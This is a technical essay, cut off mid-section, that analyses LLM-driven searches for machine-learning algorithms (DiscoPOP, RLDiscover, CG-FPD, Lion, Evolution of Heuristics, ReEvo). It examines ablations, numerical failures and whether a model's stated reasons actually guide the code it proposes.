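0.0622 × 1.141 + 0.0135 × 0.981 + 0.9243 × 4.086 = 3.861.

| Region | Share of pairs (%) | Average gap as printed | Average gap after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the valley | 6.22 | 4.086 | 1.141 |
| Between valley and ridge | 1.35 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Above the ridge | 92.43 | 1.141 | 4.086 |
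| All pairs, from the rows above | 100 | 1.322 | 3.861 |

The confidence intervals also support this. The interval around 4.086 is ±0.045, nearly as narrow as the ±0.043 for the full training set, which makes sense if 4.086 was calculated from 92% of the pairs but not if it was calculated from 6%. The arithmetic would also work if the shares were swapped instead, but then the trained model would favour the rejected review in more than nine out of ten pairs.

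With the rows corrected, the pairs between the valley and the ridge no longer stand out, because those below the valley are almost as ambiguous, with an average gap of 1.141 against 0.981. In the paper's test, that difference has a p-value of 4.29%, just under the usual 5% threshold. The pairs between the valley and the ridge contrast sharply only with those above the ridge, which the model has learned successfully.

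The choice of region is also questionable. Pairs caught in the valley should settle around -2.37, with some scatter on both sides, so some would fall in the "below" row. The slope leads every pair below the ridge towards the valley, even one at ρ = -50. If the catchment includes all of these, it holds 7.6% of the pairs, with an average gap of 1.11.

This version seems to support the hypothesis better, since the whole catchment is full of ambiguous pairs, but DPO would probably produce the same pattern without a valley. A model that is learning to prefer positive reviews will separate a rave from a complaint long before it separates two lukewarm reviews, so ambiguous pairs end up with low values of ρ under almost any loss. The test therefore needs a control in which a model is trained with DPO on the same data, to see whether the 7.6% of pairs with the lowest ρ also have an average gap of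 about 1.1. If they do, the valley is trapping only pairs that DPO would also leave at low ρ.

The signed difference between the two scores would test the hypothesis as stated more directly. The analysis uses the absolute difference, which shows that a pair is close but not whether its label is wrong. A negative signed difference would mark each pair in which the "chosen" review was in fact the less positive one, and those pairs could then be counted inside and outside the catchment for both DiscoPOP and DPO.

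Even if a positive result showed where mislabelled pairs go, someone would still have to show that the model writes better answers because they went there. An experimenter could flip a known share of the labels and see whether performance drops less with DiscoPOP than with DPO. A natural comparison for this test would be the "robust" version of DPO in Hugging Face's training software, which is designed for a known rate of flipped labels.

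### What happens at other values of β

Lu and colleagues also trained the film-review model with nine values of β from 0.01 to 5. DiscoPOP failed at the lowest value and at the two highest, 2.5 and 5. The researchers think this is probably because the search used only β = 0.05.

They report using the corrected formula for these runs, so changing β only stretches or squeezes the curve along the ρ axis. The valley lies at -0.119/β and the ridge at 0.072/β:

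| β | Valley (ρ) | Ridge (ρ) | Result in the film-review experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | -11.9 | 7.2 | Stuck, mostly negative reviews |
| 0.025 | -4.7 | 2.9 | Converged |
| 0.05 | -2.4 | 1.4 | Converged |
| 0.1 | -1.2 | 0.7 | Converged |
| 1 | -0.12 | 0.07 | Converged |
| 2.5 | -0.05 | 0.03 | Collapsed |

At β = 0.01, the model kept writing negative reviews and earned a reward of only about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suggest that training was stuck in the valley, and the calculations support this. The valley is at -11.9, five times as far from zero as it was in the search, and the values of ρ would need a standard deviation of about 15 instead of 3 before the average push turned positive. A model that settles there clearly prefers the rejected reviews, which in this dataset are the negative ones. This explanation, in which the valley is a trap, fits the formula better than any other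 they offer for DiscoPOP's behaviour.

The collapse at 2.5 and 5 looked different. The loss spiked, then the log recorded a loss of 0 while the model produced NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). The researchers suspect a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss, and propose gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update's gradient. But the loss's slope with respect to βρ never exceeds about 0.82 in that part, which is less than DPO's slope on badly wrong pairs.

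The loss calculation suggests another cause. The code computes exp(-βρ) for every pair, even when the weight on that term is zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the result overflows to infinity once -βρ passes about 88.7, and multiplying that by a weight of zero gives NaN. With β at 0.05, ρ would have to fall to about -1,774 for this to happen, but it only has to fall to -36 with β at 2.5 and to -18 with β at 5.

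One such pair can ruin the whole model, because the NaN spreads through the shared gradient. Gradient clipping would not help, since the size of a NaN gradient is also NaN, but limiting -βρ before taking the exponential would. The recorded loss of 0 may be an artefact of Hugging Face's software, which filters invalid losses out of its logs by default and so can show a loss of 0 for a run that has broken down. All of this is inferred from the code, and recording the lowest ρ in each batch would confirm or refute it.

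GPT-4's original code has a worse problem at these settings, in the formula itself. Its weight is σ(ρ), which is close to exp(ρ) when ρ is very negative. The exponential part of the loss is then about exp((1 - β)ρ), which grows without limit as ρ falls if β is above 1. With β at 2.5 and ρ at -10, it is over three million, compared with a DPO loss of 25. The failures in the experiment would also fit this explanation, since β = 1 worked and 2.5 did not, so it would be worth checking which version of the code those runs used.

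How a loss behaves away from its best settings may matter more than its best score. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) compared DPO, a length-normalized version of it, and SimPO, a loss that needs no reference model. The three performed similarly at their best settings, but their results changed in very different ways as the settings moved away from these. The film-review experiment suggests that DiscoPOP works over a range of at least 0.025 to 1, which is wide enough for ordinary use. But this is only one experiment with a small model, and the lower limit could change with the data or the learning rate.

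### Whether a valley is a help or a hazard

Later work on preference losses bears on DiscoPOP mostly indirectly, and no independent team appears to have repeated the noisy-label test. *RePO* (2025) makes a theoretical case for convex losses. It treats preference learning as a classification problem in which the ideal loss is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 for a correct one. Training can't optimize this loss directly because it is flat almost everywhere, so the paper argues for its closest convex approximation, a hinge-shaped function. It presents resistance to poor local minima as a benefit of this choice, which is relevant to DiscoPOP because the valley in its loss is a local minimum.

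However, a loss that is convex in ρ is still not convex in the billions of internal settings that determine ρ, so even a hinge loss doesn't guarantee that training finds the best model. This theory gives a reason to be wary of the valley, but it doesn't show that the valley does harm at β = 0.05.

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, come closer to testing which losses work best with noisy labels. They searched for preference losses, represented by small neural networks, in simulated robot-control tasks, where the true reward is known and the experimenters can flip labels at a chosen rate. In each round, the search made 256 slightly altered versions of the network, trained an agent with each, and moved towards the versions whose agents earned more reward.

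For noisy data, they found a loss that clearly beat the existing methods they tested. The loss had no valley, because the search allowed only functions that always increase. So a loss doesn't need a valley to cope with wrong labels, at least in these tasks. But the result doesn't show that a valley is useless, because the search excluded losses that have one.

Alfano and colleagues identified a different feature as the main distinction of their discovered losses, which keep training the agent well after the chosen behaviour has become more likely than the rejected one. DiscoPOP shows a similar tendency on the right-hand side of its curve, where its push is 37% stronger than DPO's at ρ = 20. The similarity is at best a hint, because the finding by Alfano and colleagues comes from robot simulations and the two papers share an author, Jakob Foerster.

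DiscoPOP has become a standard option. As of 2026, Hugging Face still lists it in its manual, with the comment that it outperformed other losses on film reviews, Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval in the original paper. This overstates the result on the summaries, where DPO was slightly ahead on most measures.

The software exposes τ as a setting, which makes one useful experiment easy. The slope at ρ = 0 is 0.077/τ - 0.75, which is negative when τ is above about 0.10. When τ is above about 0.11, the loss falls continuously from left to right. Anyone with the original training recipe can therefore remove the valley and the reversed slope at the start of training by changing only τ, while keeping DPO's loss on the far left and the exponential loss on the far right.

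## Testing whether the named mechanism produces the gain

If removing the valley from DiscoPOP left the scores unchanged, the valley could hardly be the reason for the gain. Reading the code can rule a mechanism out, as it did for DBAQL's unused quantile, but showing that a mechanism helps takes experiments like this one.

### Five kinds of experiment

The most direct experiment is an ablation that removes only the part in question. If the score drops, the program needs that part, but perhaps for a trivial reason, because removing it often changes something else too, such as the overall size of the loss, and the other settings may suit the old version better. An unchanged score is ambiguous when two parts do the same job. If a loss both caps large errors and gives them less weight, removing either feature alone might not lower the score, and only removing both would show that they matter.

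Replacing the mechanism with something simpler tests which of its properties matter. For example, if plain DPO with β at 0.056 scored as well as DBAQL, blending two losses would be unnecessary.

Adding the part to a plain baseline tests whether it is enough to produce the gain by itself. A part that fails this test may still matter in combination with others. The baseline has to be well implemented, because a new part may only make up for a flaw that better implementations don't have.

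Removing, replacing or adding a part can show that it matters, but not why. To test the stated reason, an experimenter has to predict where the gain should disappear or grow if the reason is right, and then train in that setting. For any loss that supposedly copes with wrong labels, one such setting would be data with flipped labels, as in the test outlined for DiscoPOP. The experimenter has to make the prediction before the runs, because otherwise it is only another post-hoc explanation.

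Researchers can also repeat the search to see whether it finds the same part again, in case the first result was luck. But a language model may propose a familiar technique in every run whether or not it helps, so the share of winners that contain the part means little unless it is compared with the share among all candidates.

### A complete test for PADLL

PADLL is a good example for a full test because it has only one working part, the half weight it gives to pairs with negative ρ, which GPT-4's rationale described as possible outliers or errors.

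1. Train DPO and PADLL many times with new seeds, and score them on new questions. Removing the halving turns PADLL back into DPO, so this comparison checks the gain and serves as the removal test too.
2. Halve the weight of randomly chosen pairs, as many as PADLL would discount at that step. If this does as well, it doesn't matter which pairs get the discount.
3. Train plain DPO with β at 0.033. Its push at ρ = -40 is then 3.7 times its push at ρ = 40, the same ratio as in PADLL. If this does as well, the halving is a roundabout way to get a gentler curve. A lower β also allows more drift from the reference model, so the experimenter should record the drift.
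4. Discount only pairs below ρ = -20. GPT-4 wrote of heavily mismatched choices, so this version should keep most of the gain.
5. Add the same halving to the hinge loss, to see whether it helps outside DPO.
6. Flip the labels of 0, 10, 20 and 30% of the training pairs. If GPT-4 was right, PADLL's lead over DPO should grow with each step, and flipped pairs should be far more common among the discounted pairs than in the data as a whole.
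7. Repeat the search several times and count how often a discount for misranked pairs appears among all candidates and among the best ones.

Suppose the gain is real and disappears under random halving, but the lead over DPO is the same at every rate of flipped labels. Then the halving produces the gain, but GPT-4's reason for the halving is probably wrong.

The number of runs needed depends on the noise in the scores. If we again assume a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting PADLL's lead of about 0.05 on MT-Bench takes about 55 runs of each version, or 27 hours per version on the DiscoPOP team's eight chips.

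### A part that many searches found

RLDiscover, the system that Li and colleagues built, provides the largest set of winners for such questions. It works on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Most of its algorithms train two networks, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The language model may edit five components of a working program:

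- the encoding of what the agent observes
- the target that the critic should predict
- the critic's loss
- the policy's loss
- a bonus added to the reward to encourage exploration

Each run has a budget of 240 candidate programs. At first the language model changes one component at a time, and a selection rule directs more attempts to components where changes have brought gains. The system then merges the best versions, and the language model may rewrite all five components together.

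After discarding duplicates, the system trains the remaining candidates, about 230, for 50,000 steps with one seed. About 18 go on to 200,000 steps with two seeds, and five to a million steps with three seeds. This takes about 87 GPU-hours per run, compared with an estimated 1,330 to train every candidate in full.

The searches covered 26 pairs of task and algorithm, and the winner beat its starting program on every pair. Li and colleagues also repeated nine of the searches from stronger open-source programs. SAC, PPO and DQN in the table are standard algorithms.

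| Algorithm and starting program | Tasks | Median gain (%) | Winners with a robust critic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, the team's own version | 17 | 39.8 | 16 of 17 |
| PPO, the team's own version | 5 | 83.6 | 5 of 5 |
| DQN, the team's own version | 4 | 32.1 | 3 of 4 |
| SAC, open-source versions | 9 | 2.6 | Not counted separately |

The gains are much smaller when the search starts from a better program. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the search raised the score of the team's own SAC implementation from 5,094 to 9,054. CleanRL's open-source version, with the same network size and settings, scores 11,002 without any search. Some of the discovered parts may therefore fix weaknesses in the original program.

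Six of the nine gains over open-source versions are smaller than the combined standard deviation across seeds (the square root of the sum of the two programs' variances). All nine gains are positive, which would happen by chance one time in 512 if the tasks were independent, so the searches probably found some real improvement. Li and colleagues retrained the winning programs before reporting their results, which reduces selection bias, but they used the same three seeds as in the selection.

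Averages over three seeds can also hide how many seeds succeeded. In a robot-arm task of picking up an object and placing it, the winner's returns were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so it learned the task on only one seed. In a peg-insertion task, the reported gain of 167% reflects two successful seeds, compared with one for the baseline.

The recurring discovery is the robust critic loss. The standard critic loss squares the prediction error, so its slope grows with the error. A robust loss such as the Huber loss is quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it, which limits the influence of any single error. Li and colleagues explain that early in training, a critic learns from its own unreliable predictions, so large errors are often noise.

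This is a sensible reason, but no experiment in the paper removes the robust loss from a winning program. The main ablations, which comprise 144 search runs, remove parts of the search, such as the stage of single-component edits. Li and colleagues also write that robust losses are "better on 16/17 tasks", but that figure counts the winning programs that contain a robust loss and doesn't come from comparing robust losses with squared ones.

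The count is stronger evidence that selection favours a robust loss if the language model rarely proposes one. DQN used the Huber loss, which is robust, in 2015, so a language model has surely seen it often. If 90% of all candidates had a robust loss, at least 16 of 17 winners would have one about half the time even if the loss made no difference. If only 30% had one, the count would be very strong evidence that selection favours it.

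A neutral component can also survive the merging stage, because the system keeps any component that doesn't lower the score. The early stage of each search produces a rough version of the missing evidence, since every candidate there differs from its parent in one component. But those scores come from runs with one seed and a twentieth of the full training.

### What the winning programs execute

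Li and colleagues described the winners by reading the code that runs, not the language model's summaries of its changes. This made a large difference for DQN. Comments in three of the four winners present a new way of combining two critics as the main change, but the training program supplies only one critic, so that code never runs. The LunarLander winner is also presented as having an adaptive discount for future rewards, but that code is in the same unreachable branch. All four programs contain code for a new critic target, but none of them runs it.

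All 17 SAC winners also contain an unreachable branch, left over from a shared template.

The name of a component that affects training can mislead an experimenter. The "exploration" function multiplies the task's reward by five in the winning objective for cheetah-run and by ten in the one for quadruped-walk. Someone who switched off this function to test its novelty bonus would also cut the task's reward to a fifth in the first case and a tenth in the second.

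The multiplier probably interacts with the critic loss too. Multiplying the reward by five makes prediction errors roughly five times as large, so many more of them exceed the threshold of 1 in cheetah-run's Huber loss. Testing either change would require four versions of the program, one for each combination of including or omitting the two changes.

On the robot-arm tasks, the gain is more likely to come from changes to the observations and reward than from the robust loss. Every winner there turns the raw observations into geometric features made for the task, such as distances to the object, and adds reward for getting closer to the goal. In a pushing task, the average return rose from 5 to 1,825, the largest ratio in the study. Giving the original SAC the same features and extra reward, but keeping its squared error, would show how much of that rise comes from changes to the learning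 algorithm.

PPO normally includes a bonus for varied actions. The winning PPO program for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, reverses the sign and penalizes variety, yet it scored 3,526 against the baseline's 1,920. The penalty may help on this task, or the program's other changes may outweigh the harm it does. Flipping that sign back and retraining would show whether the penalty helps.

### Reading the Ant program

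Reading the code can also suggest why a search did poorly. On Ant, a four-legged running robot, the search raised the score by only 1.4%, from 3,733 to 3,786. Li and colleagues found that three of the winner's five components were unchanged, including the squared-error critic loss that every other SAC winner had replaced. They concluded that the search had explored too little and that the task still had room for improvement. Their remedy was to start from a stronger program, and a search that began with CleanRL's SAC raised the score from 4,075 to 5,189, a gain of 27.3% and the largest from any open-source start.

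A score alone could not have suggested this diagnosis, but the follow-up is a weak test of it. The team restarted the search on all nine locomotion tasks, so the restart was not specific to Ant. It also changed both the starting program and the random course of the search, so their effects can't be separated. A small gain is also an unreliable sign of a failed search. Quadruped-walk gained even less, 0.9%, despite having a robust loss, probably because its baseline already scored 932 out of 1,000.

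It is also unclear which Ant program the count of 17 winners includes. Li and colleagues write that for each task they took the better of the winners from the two starting points, which for Ant would be the program that scored 5,189. If so, the successful program kept the squared error, and the missing robust loss does not explain the earlier failure. Putting a Huber loss into the weaker Ant winner and training it with ten new seeds would test the diagnosis directly.

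### Moving winners to other tasks

Li and colleagues tested four SAC winners on locomotion tasks that the search had not used to select them. Scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task on which the program evolved | Other tasks improved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 |
| Walker-walk | 7 of 8 | +0.097 |
| Quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | +0.083 |
| Walker2d, an earlier winner | 2 of 8 | -0.134 |

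The results show that three of the programs contain something useful beyond their own task, but not which part is useful, because each program makes several changes at once. The baseline is also the team's own SAC, which is weaker than CleanRL's. On HalfCheetah, the best of the four programs raised the score from 0.340 to 0.494, but CleanRL's unmodified SAC reaches 0.733.

Li and colleagues attribute the Walker2d program's failure to thresholds at fixed step counts, and recommend expressing such schedules as a share of total training. This helps when training lengths differ, but every run in this comparison lasted a million steps, so a threshold at step 300,000 always came 30% of the way through. Writing it as a percentage would not have changed the program's behaviour, so the fixed step counts can't explain the failure. The schedule may still be wrong for other tasks, and some other part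 of the program may be at fault.

### Adding a part that the search had left out

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tested a single mechanism by adding it to a winning learning rule. They had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write whole rules and prohibited most standard ideas, including critics that learn from their own later predictions. The system trained each candidate on five tasks with five seeds per task.

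One of the two best programs, CG-FPD, learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It uses these predictions to score short plans and trains the policy to copy the first action of the plans that score best. It does not estimate the reward that comes after a plan ends.

The name leaves some doubt about which mechanism to test, because Sygkounas and colleagues expand it once as "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation" and once as "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation". Their description of the winning program includes a cross-entropy method, which samples many plans and then samples again around the best, but no measure of confidence. The program also uses imitation, although the original prompt had ruled out both imitation and cross-entropy methods.

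The experiment added an estimate of later reward to the planner's score as a limited bonus. Higher is better in every row, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

| Task | CG-FPD | With the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 241.2 ± 11.0 | 194.7 ± 7.0 |
| MountainCar | -105.8 ± 10.5 | -122.1 ± 7.3 |
| Reacher | -2.67 ± 0.15 | -3.27 ± 0.11 |

Sygkounas and colleagues infer that CG-FPD is not held back by its lack of long-term estimates, and that such estimates bias the planner but make training more stable. This version of the value estimate clearly made this program worse. With five seeds, scores fell by about eight standard errors on LunarLander and by nearly three even on MountainCar.

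The broader inference doesn't follow, because the estimate itself may have been poor. The code trains it on rewards after subtracting their median, dividing by their typical spread and squashing the result to between -1 and 1. A reward three times that spread above the median becomes 0.995, so in LunarLander the 100 points for a safe landing count for hardly more than an ordinary good step.

On MountainCar, the formula seems to remove all information from the reward. Every step has a reward of -1, so the median is also -1, the adjusted reward is always 0, and the correct value estimate is 0 everywhere. The planner divides the estimate by its standard deviation, so the bonus may be amplified noise. This is an inference from the published formulas, and a plot of the value estimates would confirm or refute it.

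The comparison also favoured the original program, whose settings Sygkounas and colleagues had tuned after the search. For the new version, they tried three strengths of the bonus and kept everything else fixed. CG-FPD already did fairly well on the three tasks used, but on Walker2d it scored 1,604 against 4,595 for SAC, which uses long-term estimates. The effect of lacking those estimates would be more likely to show on Walker2d.

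The evidence on stability is weaker than the evidence on scores. The standard deviation fell on all three tasks, but with five runs per group, one standard deviation would have to be about three times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The largest ratio is about 1.6. The standard deviations also measure the spread of the runs' best scores, not how steady each run was.

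Removing the planner would show more about why CG-FPD works. The planner's published score includes a bonus for plans that don't end the episode, but on MountainCar the episode ends early when the car succeeds, so the bonus favors plans that don't reach the goal. Unless tuning made that bonus negligible, something else in the program must be getting the car up the hill.

### Lion, and a theory that came later

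A discovery can take a long time to explain fully, even when many people use and study it. One example is Lion, an optimizer that does the same job as AdamW. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that started with AdamW, inserted, deleted and altered lines of its code at random, and kept the versions that trained small models best. The search didn't use a language model, so Lion came with no stated rationale.

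The researchers first had to find out what the program did. By the end of a typical search, about 70% of a program's lines had no effect on its output, and software deleted them. The researchers then removed a clipping step and an arcsine because results were no worse without them. They also replaced a division of a number by its own absolute value with the number's sign. The simplified rule is

change in weight = -learning rate × [sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λ × weight],

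where g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients and λ sets the strength of weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. After each step, m becomes 0.99m + 0.01g.

Lion is short for "evolved sign momentum", but the sign alone does not explain its gain over AdamW. Chen, Liang and colleagues tested versions that take the sign of a single running average. With a mid-sized model on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, these versions reached 79.5% and 79.9% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for AdamW and 80.8% for Lion. The gain thus depends on averaging in two stages, which gives the newest gradient about eleven times the weight of the one before it.

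That result also limits what a rediscovery can prove. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search arrived at sign-based updates, and presents this as "convergent evidence" that they work. But the new optimizer also keeps the adaptive terms of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, so the rediscovery alone doesn't show whether using the sign improved it.

Chen, Liang and colleagues suggested that the sign operation in Lion adds noise to the updates, which helps the model on new data. They reported that a model trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW but scored about two points better on the validation images. Lion's advantage shrank from 1.96 to 0.65 points when training used heavily altered images, which already have a similar effect. These results fit the explanation, but no experiment added the same amount of noise to AdamW.

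Eight months later, in October 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between -1/λ and 1/λ. The core of the argument is that, at each step, the sign contributes +1 or -1 and weight decay contributes λ times the weight. If λ is 10, weight decay pulls a weight of 0.2 towards zero with a strength of 2, and the sign can push back with a strength of at most 1, so the weight must shrink until it is inside ±0.1.

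Once all the weights are inside, the proof constructs a Lyapunov function, a quantity that combines the loss with the running average and can only fall as training continues. The proof applies to an idealized version of training with very small steps, and the paper analyzes ordinary steps separately.

The theory makes predictions that Chen, Liu and colleagues checked on a small image model:

- The weights should quickly move inside the bound. With λ at 10, they did so within about 200 steps.
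- Raising λ should leave the final training loss unchanged until the bound excludes the best solution, and increase it after that. The loss did start to rise only beyond a threshold.
- A larger λ should speed up early training, and it did.

An engineer can learn from these predictions what λ does, which nobody could have read off the code with confidence in early 2023. But the predictions don't explain why Lion beats AdamW. The bound requires only weight decay and the sign operation, so it also holds for the versions with a single running average, which did worse than AdamW.

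Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that, without the sign, averaging in two stages gives Nesterov momentum, a method known to speed up training on some problems. That could explain why two stages beat one. A proof that Lion converges at a faster rate than plain gradient descent on random batches would support this explanation, but *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves only that the number of steps needed grows at the same rate for both.

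*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen et al., 2026) later applied the theory to another optimizer, Muon, and derived a different bound from Lion's, which limits how far each weight matrix can stretch its input.

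## Finding out whether the stated reasons guided the search

The Lion optimizer came from a search without any stated reasons, so a search can find a useful method without them. When a language model writes reasons, they may or may not guide the search. Even correct reasons have no effect if the model would have written the same code without them.

To find out whether the stated reasons guided the search, an experimenter has to change the text that the proposing model reads or writes and see what it then proposes. Removing parts of the loss can't show this, because those experiments don't involve the proposing model.

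### Changing the reason and watching the code

In the DiscoPOP search, a thought could influence the code that followed it in the same reply. It also stayed in GPT-4's context, so it could influence later proposals.

An experimenter can test whether the thought affects the code in the same reply by writing the thought and letting the model continue. In the thought for PADLL, the model proposed less weight for pairs heavily mismatched with the reference. Suppose the experimenter changes "less" to "more" and asks for the code 100 times. If the functions now raise the weight of those pairs, the thought influences the code. If most of them still halve it, something else led the model to do so.

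To test whether a stated reason affects later proposals, an experimenter can change that one sentence in the log and keep every function and score the same. For example, after the decaying-weights loss, GPT-4 wrote that recency can help. One copy of the log could keep that sentence, and a second could replace it with a statement that the score was too close to DPO's to draw any lesson from. If 40 of 100 next proposals generated from the original log use some form of decay, compared with 20 of 100 from the edited log, the difference is about three standard errors.

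The outcome in both tests is the code itself, so neither needs a training run. Generating a few hundred replies takes far less compute than training with a few hundred losses. Training is necessary only to find out whether the influence helped.

Deleting a reason is simpler than replacing it, but the result is harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the prompt, and the model may work out the same reason from the remaining code. Substituting a reason of similar length, such as one given for a different candidate, keeps the prompt length about the same. Using neutral names and removing comments in the old code makes it harder for the model to infer the original reason.

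### Dropping old thoughts from the context

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of deleting GPT-4's earlier thoughts from its context in their smaller search, where GPT-4 proposed losses for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They used each loss to train a network for five passes through the data. They compared searches with and without the earlier thoughts, averaged over three runs, and judged the search robust to their removal. They plotted the results as curves but did not give a number for the difference.

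Withholding the scores did more harm. GPT-4 then found worse losses and improved less from one generation to the next, because it could not identify from its own reasoning alone which ideas were worth refining.

The result for thoughts is weaker than it looks, because a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in three runs. Changing how randomly GPT-4 chose its words or how the prompt arranged earlier losses also made little difference to the search, so perhaps the task was too easy to tell a good search from a slightly worse one.

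More importantly, removing old thoughts doesn't stop a model from reasoning. The instructions for the preference-loss search asked for a thought at the start of every reply, and it is unclear from the description of the CIFAR-10 test whether GPT-4 kept writing them. If it did, it still gave a new reason before each function and lacked only the record of its earlier reasons. The old code may have preserved even those. For instance, PADLL's name and its comment "Penalty decay for mismatched choices" reveal most of its rationale.

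The test therefore suggests that GPT-4 did not need a memory of its reasons on this task. Finding out whether writing a reason helped it write the next function would require running the search without a thought field.

### Searches that evolve ideas and code together

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested something close to that version in *Evolution of Heuristics*. They had GPT-3.5 write rules for packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. GPT-3.5 described each rule in a few sentences, called a "thought", and wrote it as a Python function, which a program scored on sample problems. Later prompts showed GPT-3.5 earlier rules and asked for different or better ones.

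Liu and colleagues ran four versions of this search three times each. The gap in the table is the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better.

| Earlier rules shown as | What the model writes | Gap in each run (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 2.92, 1.25, 3.53 | 2.57 |
| Thoughts | A thought, then code on a separate request | 3.72, 1.66, 1.00 | 2.13 |
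| Thoughts and code | A thought, then code on a separate request | 0.79, 0.76, 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Thoughts and code | A thought and code together | 0.68, 0.67, 0.62 | 0.66 |

Each of the three full-version runs beat all three code-only runs. If the two versions were equally good, a complete split in either direction would happen by chance one time in ten.

The two versions with a separate coding request are good evidence that thoughts can influence code, because a new idea had to be described in words before it was coded. But a search guided by thoughts alone did poorly, with an average gap of 2.13%. That was not much better than the 2.44% Liu and colleagues got by asking GPT-3.5 for 10,000 rules with no evolution, though their approach took five times as many requests. The large improvement came only when the model was given thoughts and code together.

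Another of their experiments compared a search with thoughts to one without them. Both searches used a single prompt, started from the same rules and tested the same number of candidates. The search with thoughts did better on four of six test sets. On the other two, which had large bins and many items, its final rule had gaps of about 55%, compared with 12.5% and 32.0% for the code-only rule.

The code-only searches also removed both the record of earlier ideas and the step of describing a rule before coding it at the same time. No version paired the code with wrong descriptions. If a search with shuffled descriptions also reached 0.66%, the benefit would come from writing something before the code, whether or not it was accurate.

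*ReEvo* (2024) tests written reflections, in which a language model compares earlier programs and notes what seems to make one better. The programs help a route-finding algorithm look for short tours of 100 cities. Each search for better programs could test about 100. Figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Version of the search | Tour length, problem described | Tour length, problem disguised |
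|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.40 ± 0.02 | 8.96 ± 0.82 |
| No short-term reflections | 8.46 ± 0.01 | 9.05 ± 0.83 |
| No long-term reflections | 8.61 ± 0.21 | 9.32 ± 0.71 |
| Independent programs, no evolution | 8.64 ± 0.13 | 9.74 ± 0.54 |

When the prompt described the problem, short-term reflections shortened the tours by only 0.7%, but that is well outside the spread between runs. When the prompt hid the problem behind neutral variable names, the results varied far too much between runs to show whether reflections helped.

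The paper also looked at how reflections change the sequence of programs a model writes. The model moved from one program to the next for 40 steps, without selecting the better ones. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.46 between the scores of neighbouring programs with reflections and 0.03 without them. Reflections kept the model closer to what it had just written, instead of letting it move almost at random. They also reduced the average length of a 50-city tour from 12.08 to 6.53, although the first figure had a spread of 7.15 and a few terrible programs may have raised it considerably.

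According to *ReEvo*, a large number of evaluations can hide the benefit of reflection. By that standard, the DiscoPOP search, with about 100 candidates, was small enough for reflection to matter. But its scores were much noisier than those in *ReEvo*, and a model that reflects on noisy scores may keep proposing programs similar to one that scored well by chance.

A reflection comments on existing code and scores without adding new measurements. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested a search that brings in outside information by having a model research the literature before it proposes a program. This raised the best score from 0.797 to 0.815 on a molecule task and from 2.735 to 2.981 on packing circles. These gains are evidence that research helps, but they don't show whether reflections help.

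### A preregistered test of written reasoning

A more recent experiment gave less encouraging results. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) used GLM-4.7 to build an agent that had to follow the scientific method and keep a written record. Its task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. Before each program, the agent recorded a hypothesis and a numerical prediction of the score. Afterwards, it compared the prediction with the result and updated its notes on causes.

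Smith registered the experiment's plan in advance, then removed the steps one at a time and ran each version ten times. The scores are averages for the best program after 15 evaluations, and 1 is perfect.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All written steps | 0.794 |
| No predictions | 0.843 |
| No notes on causes | 0.849 |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 0.854 |
| None of the steps | 0.846 |
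| Only the problem, the test and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Best of 15 independent programs, expected | 0.846 |

The full procedure did worse than drawing 15 independent programs and keeping the best, and used seven to eight times as much text. Smith calculates that ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more. Removing a single step changed the score by 0.049 to 0.060, so these results don't show that any one step was harmful. Smith had also predicted the opposite result, so the reversal is an exploratory finding.

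On a separate benchmark of real genomic data, the differences disappeared, and the written steps had no visible effect on the scores. The best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best from the minimal prompt 0.874 and the best independent program 0.876.

Smith reports that the steps affected which candidates appeared. In this experiment, written reasoning seems to have influenced the search without improving it. One reason may be that the agents predicted badly. Depending on the version, the score fell inside the agent's predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions didn't improve as a run went on.

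The order of writing matters too. When the prompt was loosely worded, Smith's agents sometimes wrote the hypothesis after the code, too late to guide it. GPT-4's reply format prevented this within a single reply, but an agent that edits files freely can write its reasons at any time.

Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what they learned in training and do not reason their way to new knowledge. The experiment can't support a claim that broad, because it covers only one model and one task, and removing a worksheet doesn't prevent a model from reasoning before it answers.

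### POISE and its archive of reflections

The system that Xia and colleagues built, called POISE, relies on written reflections more than the DiscoPOP search did. It starts from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models. For each mathematics problem, the model in training writes a group of eight answers, and each answer gets a reward r. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

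advantage = (r - average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

One turn of the search goes as follows.

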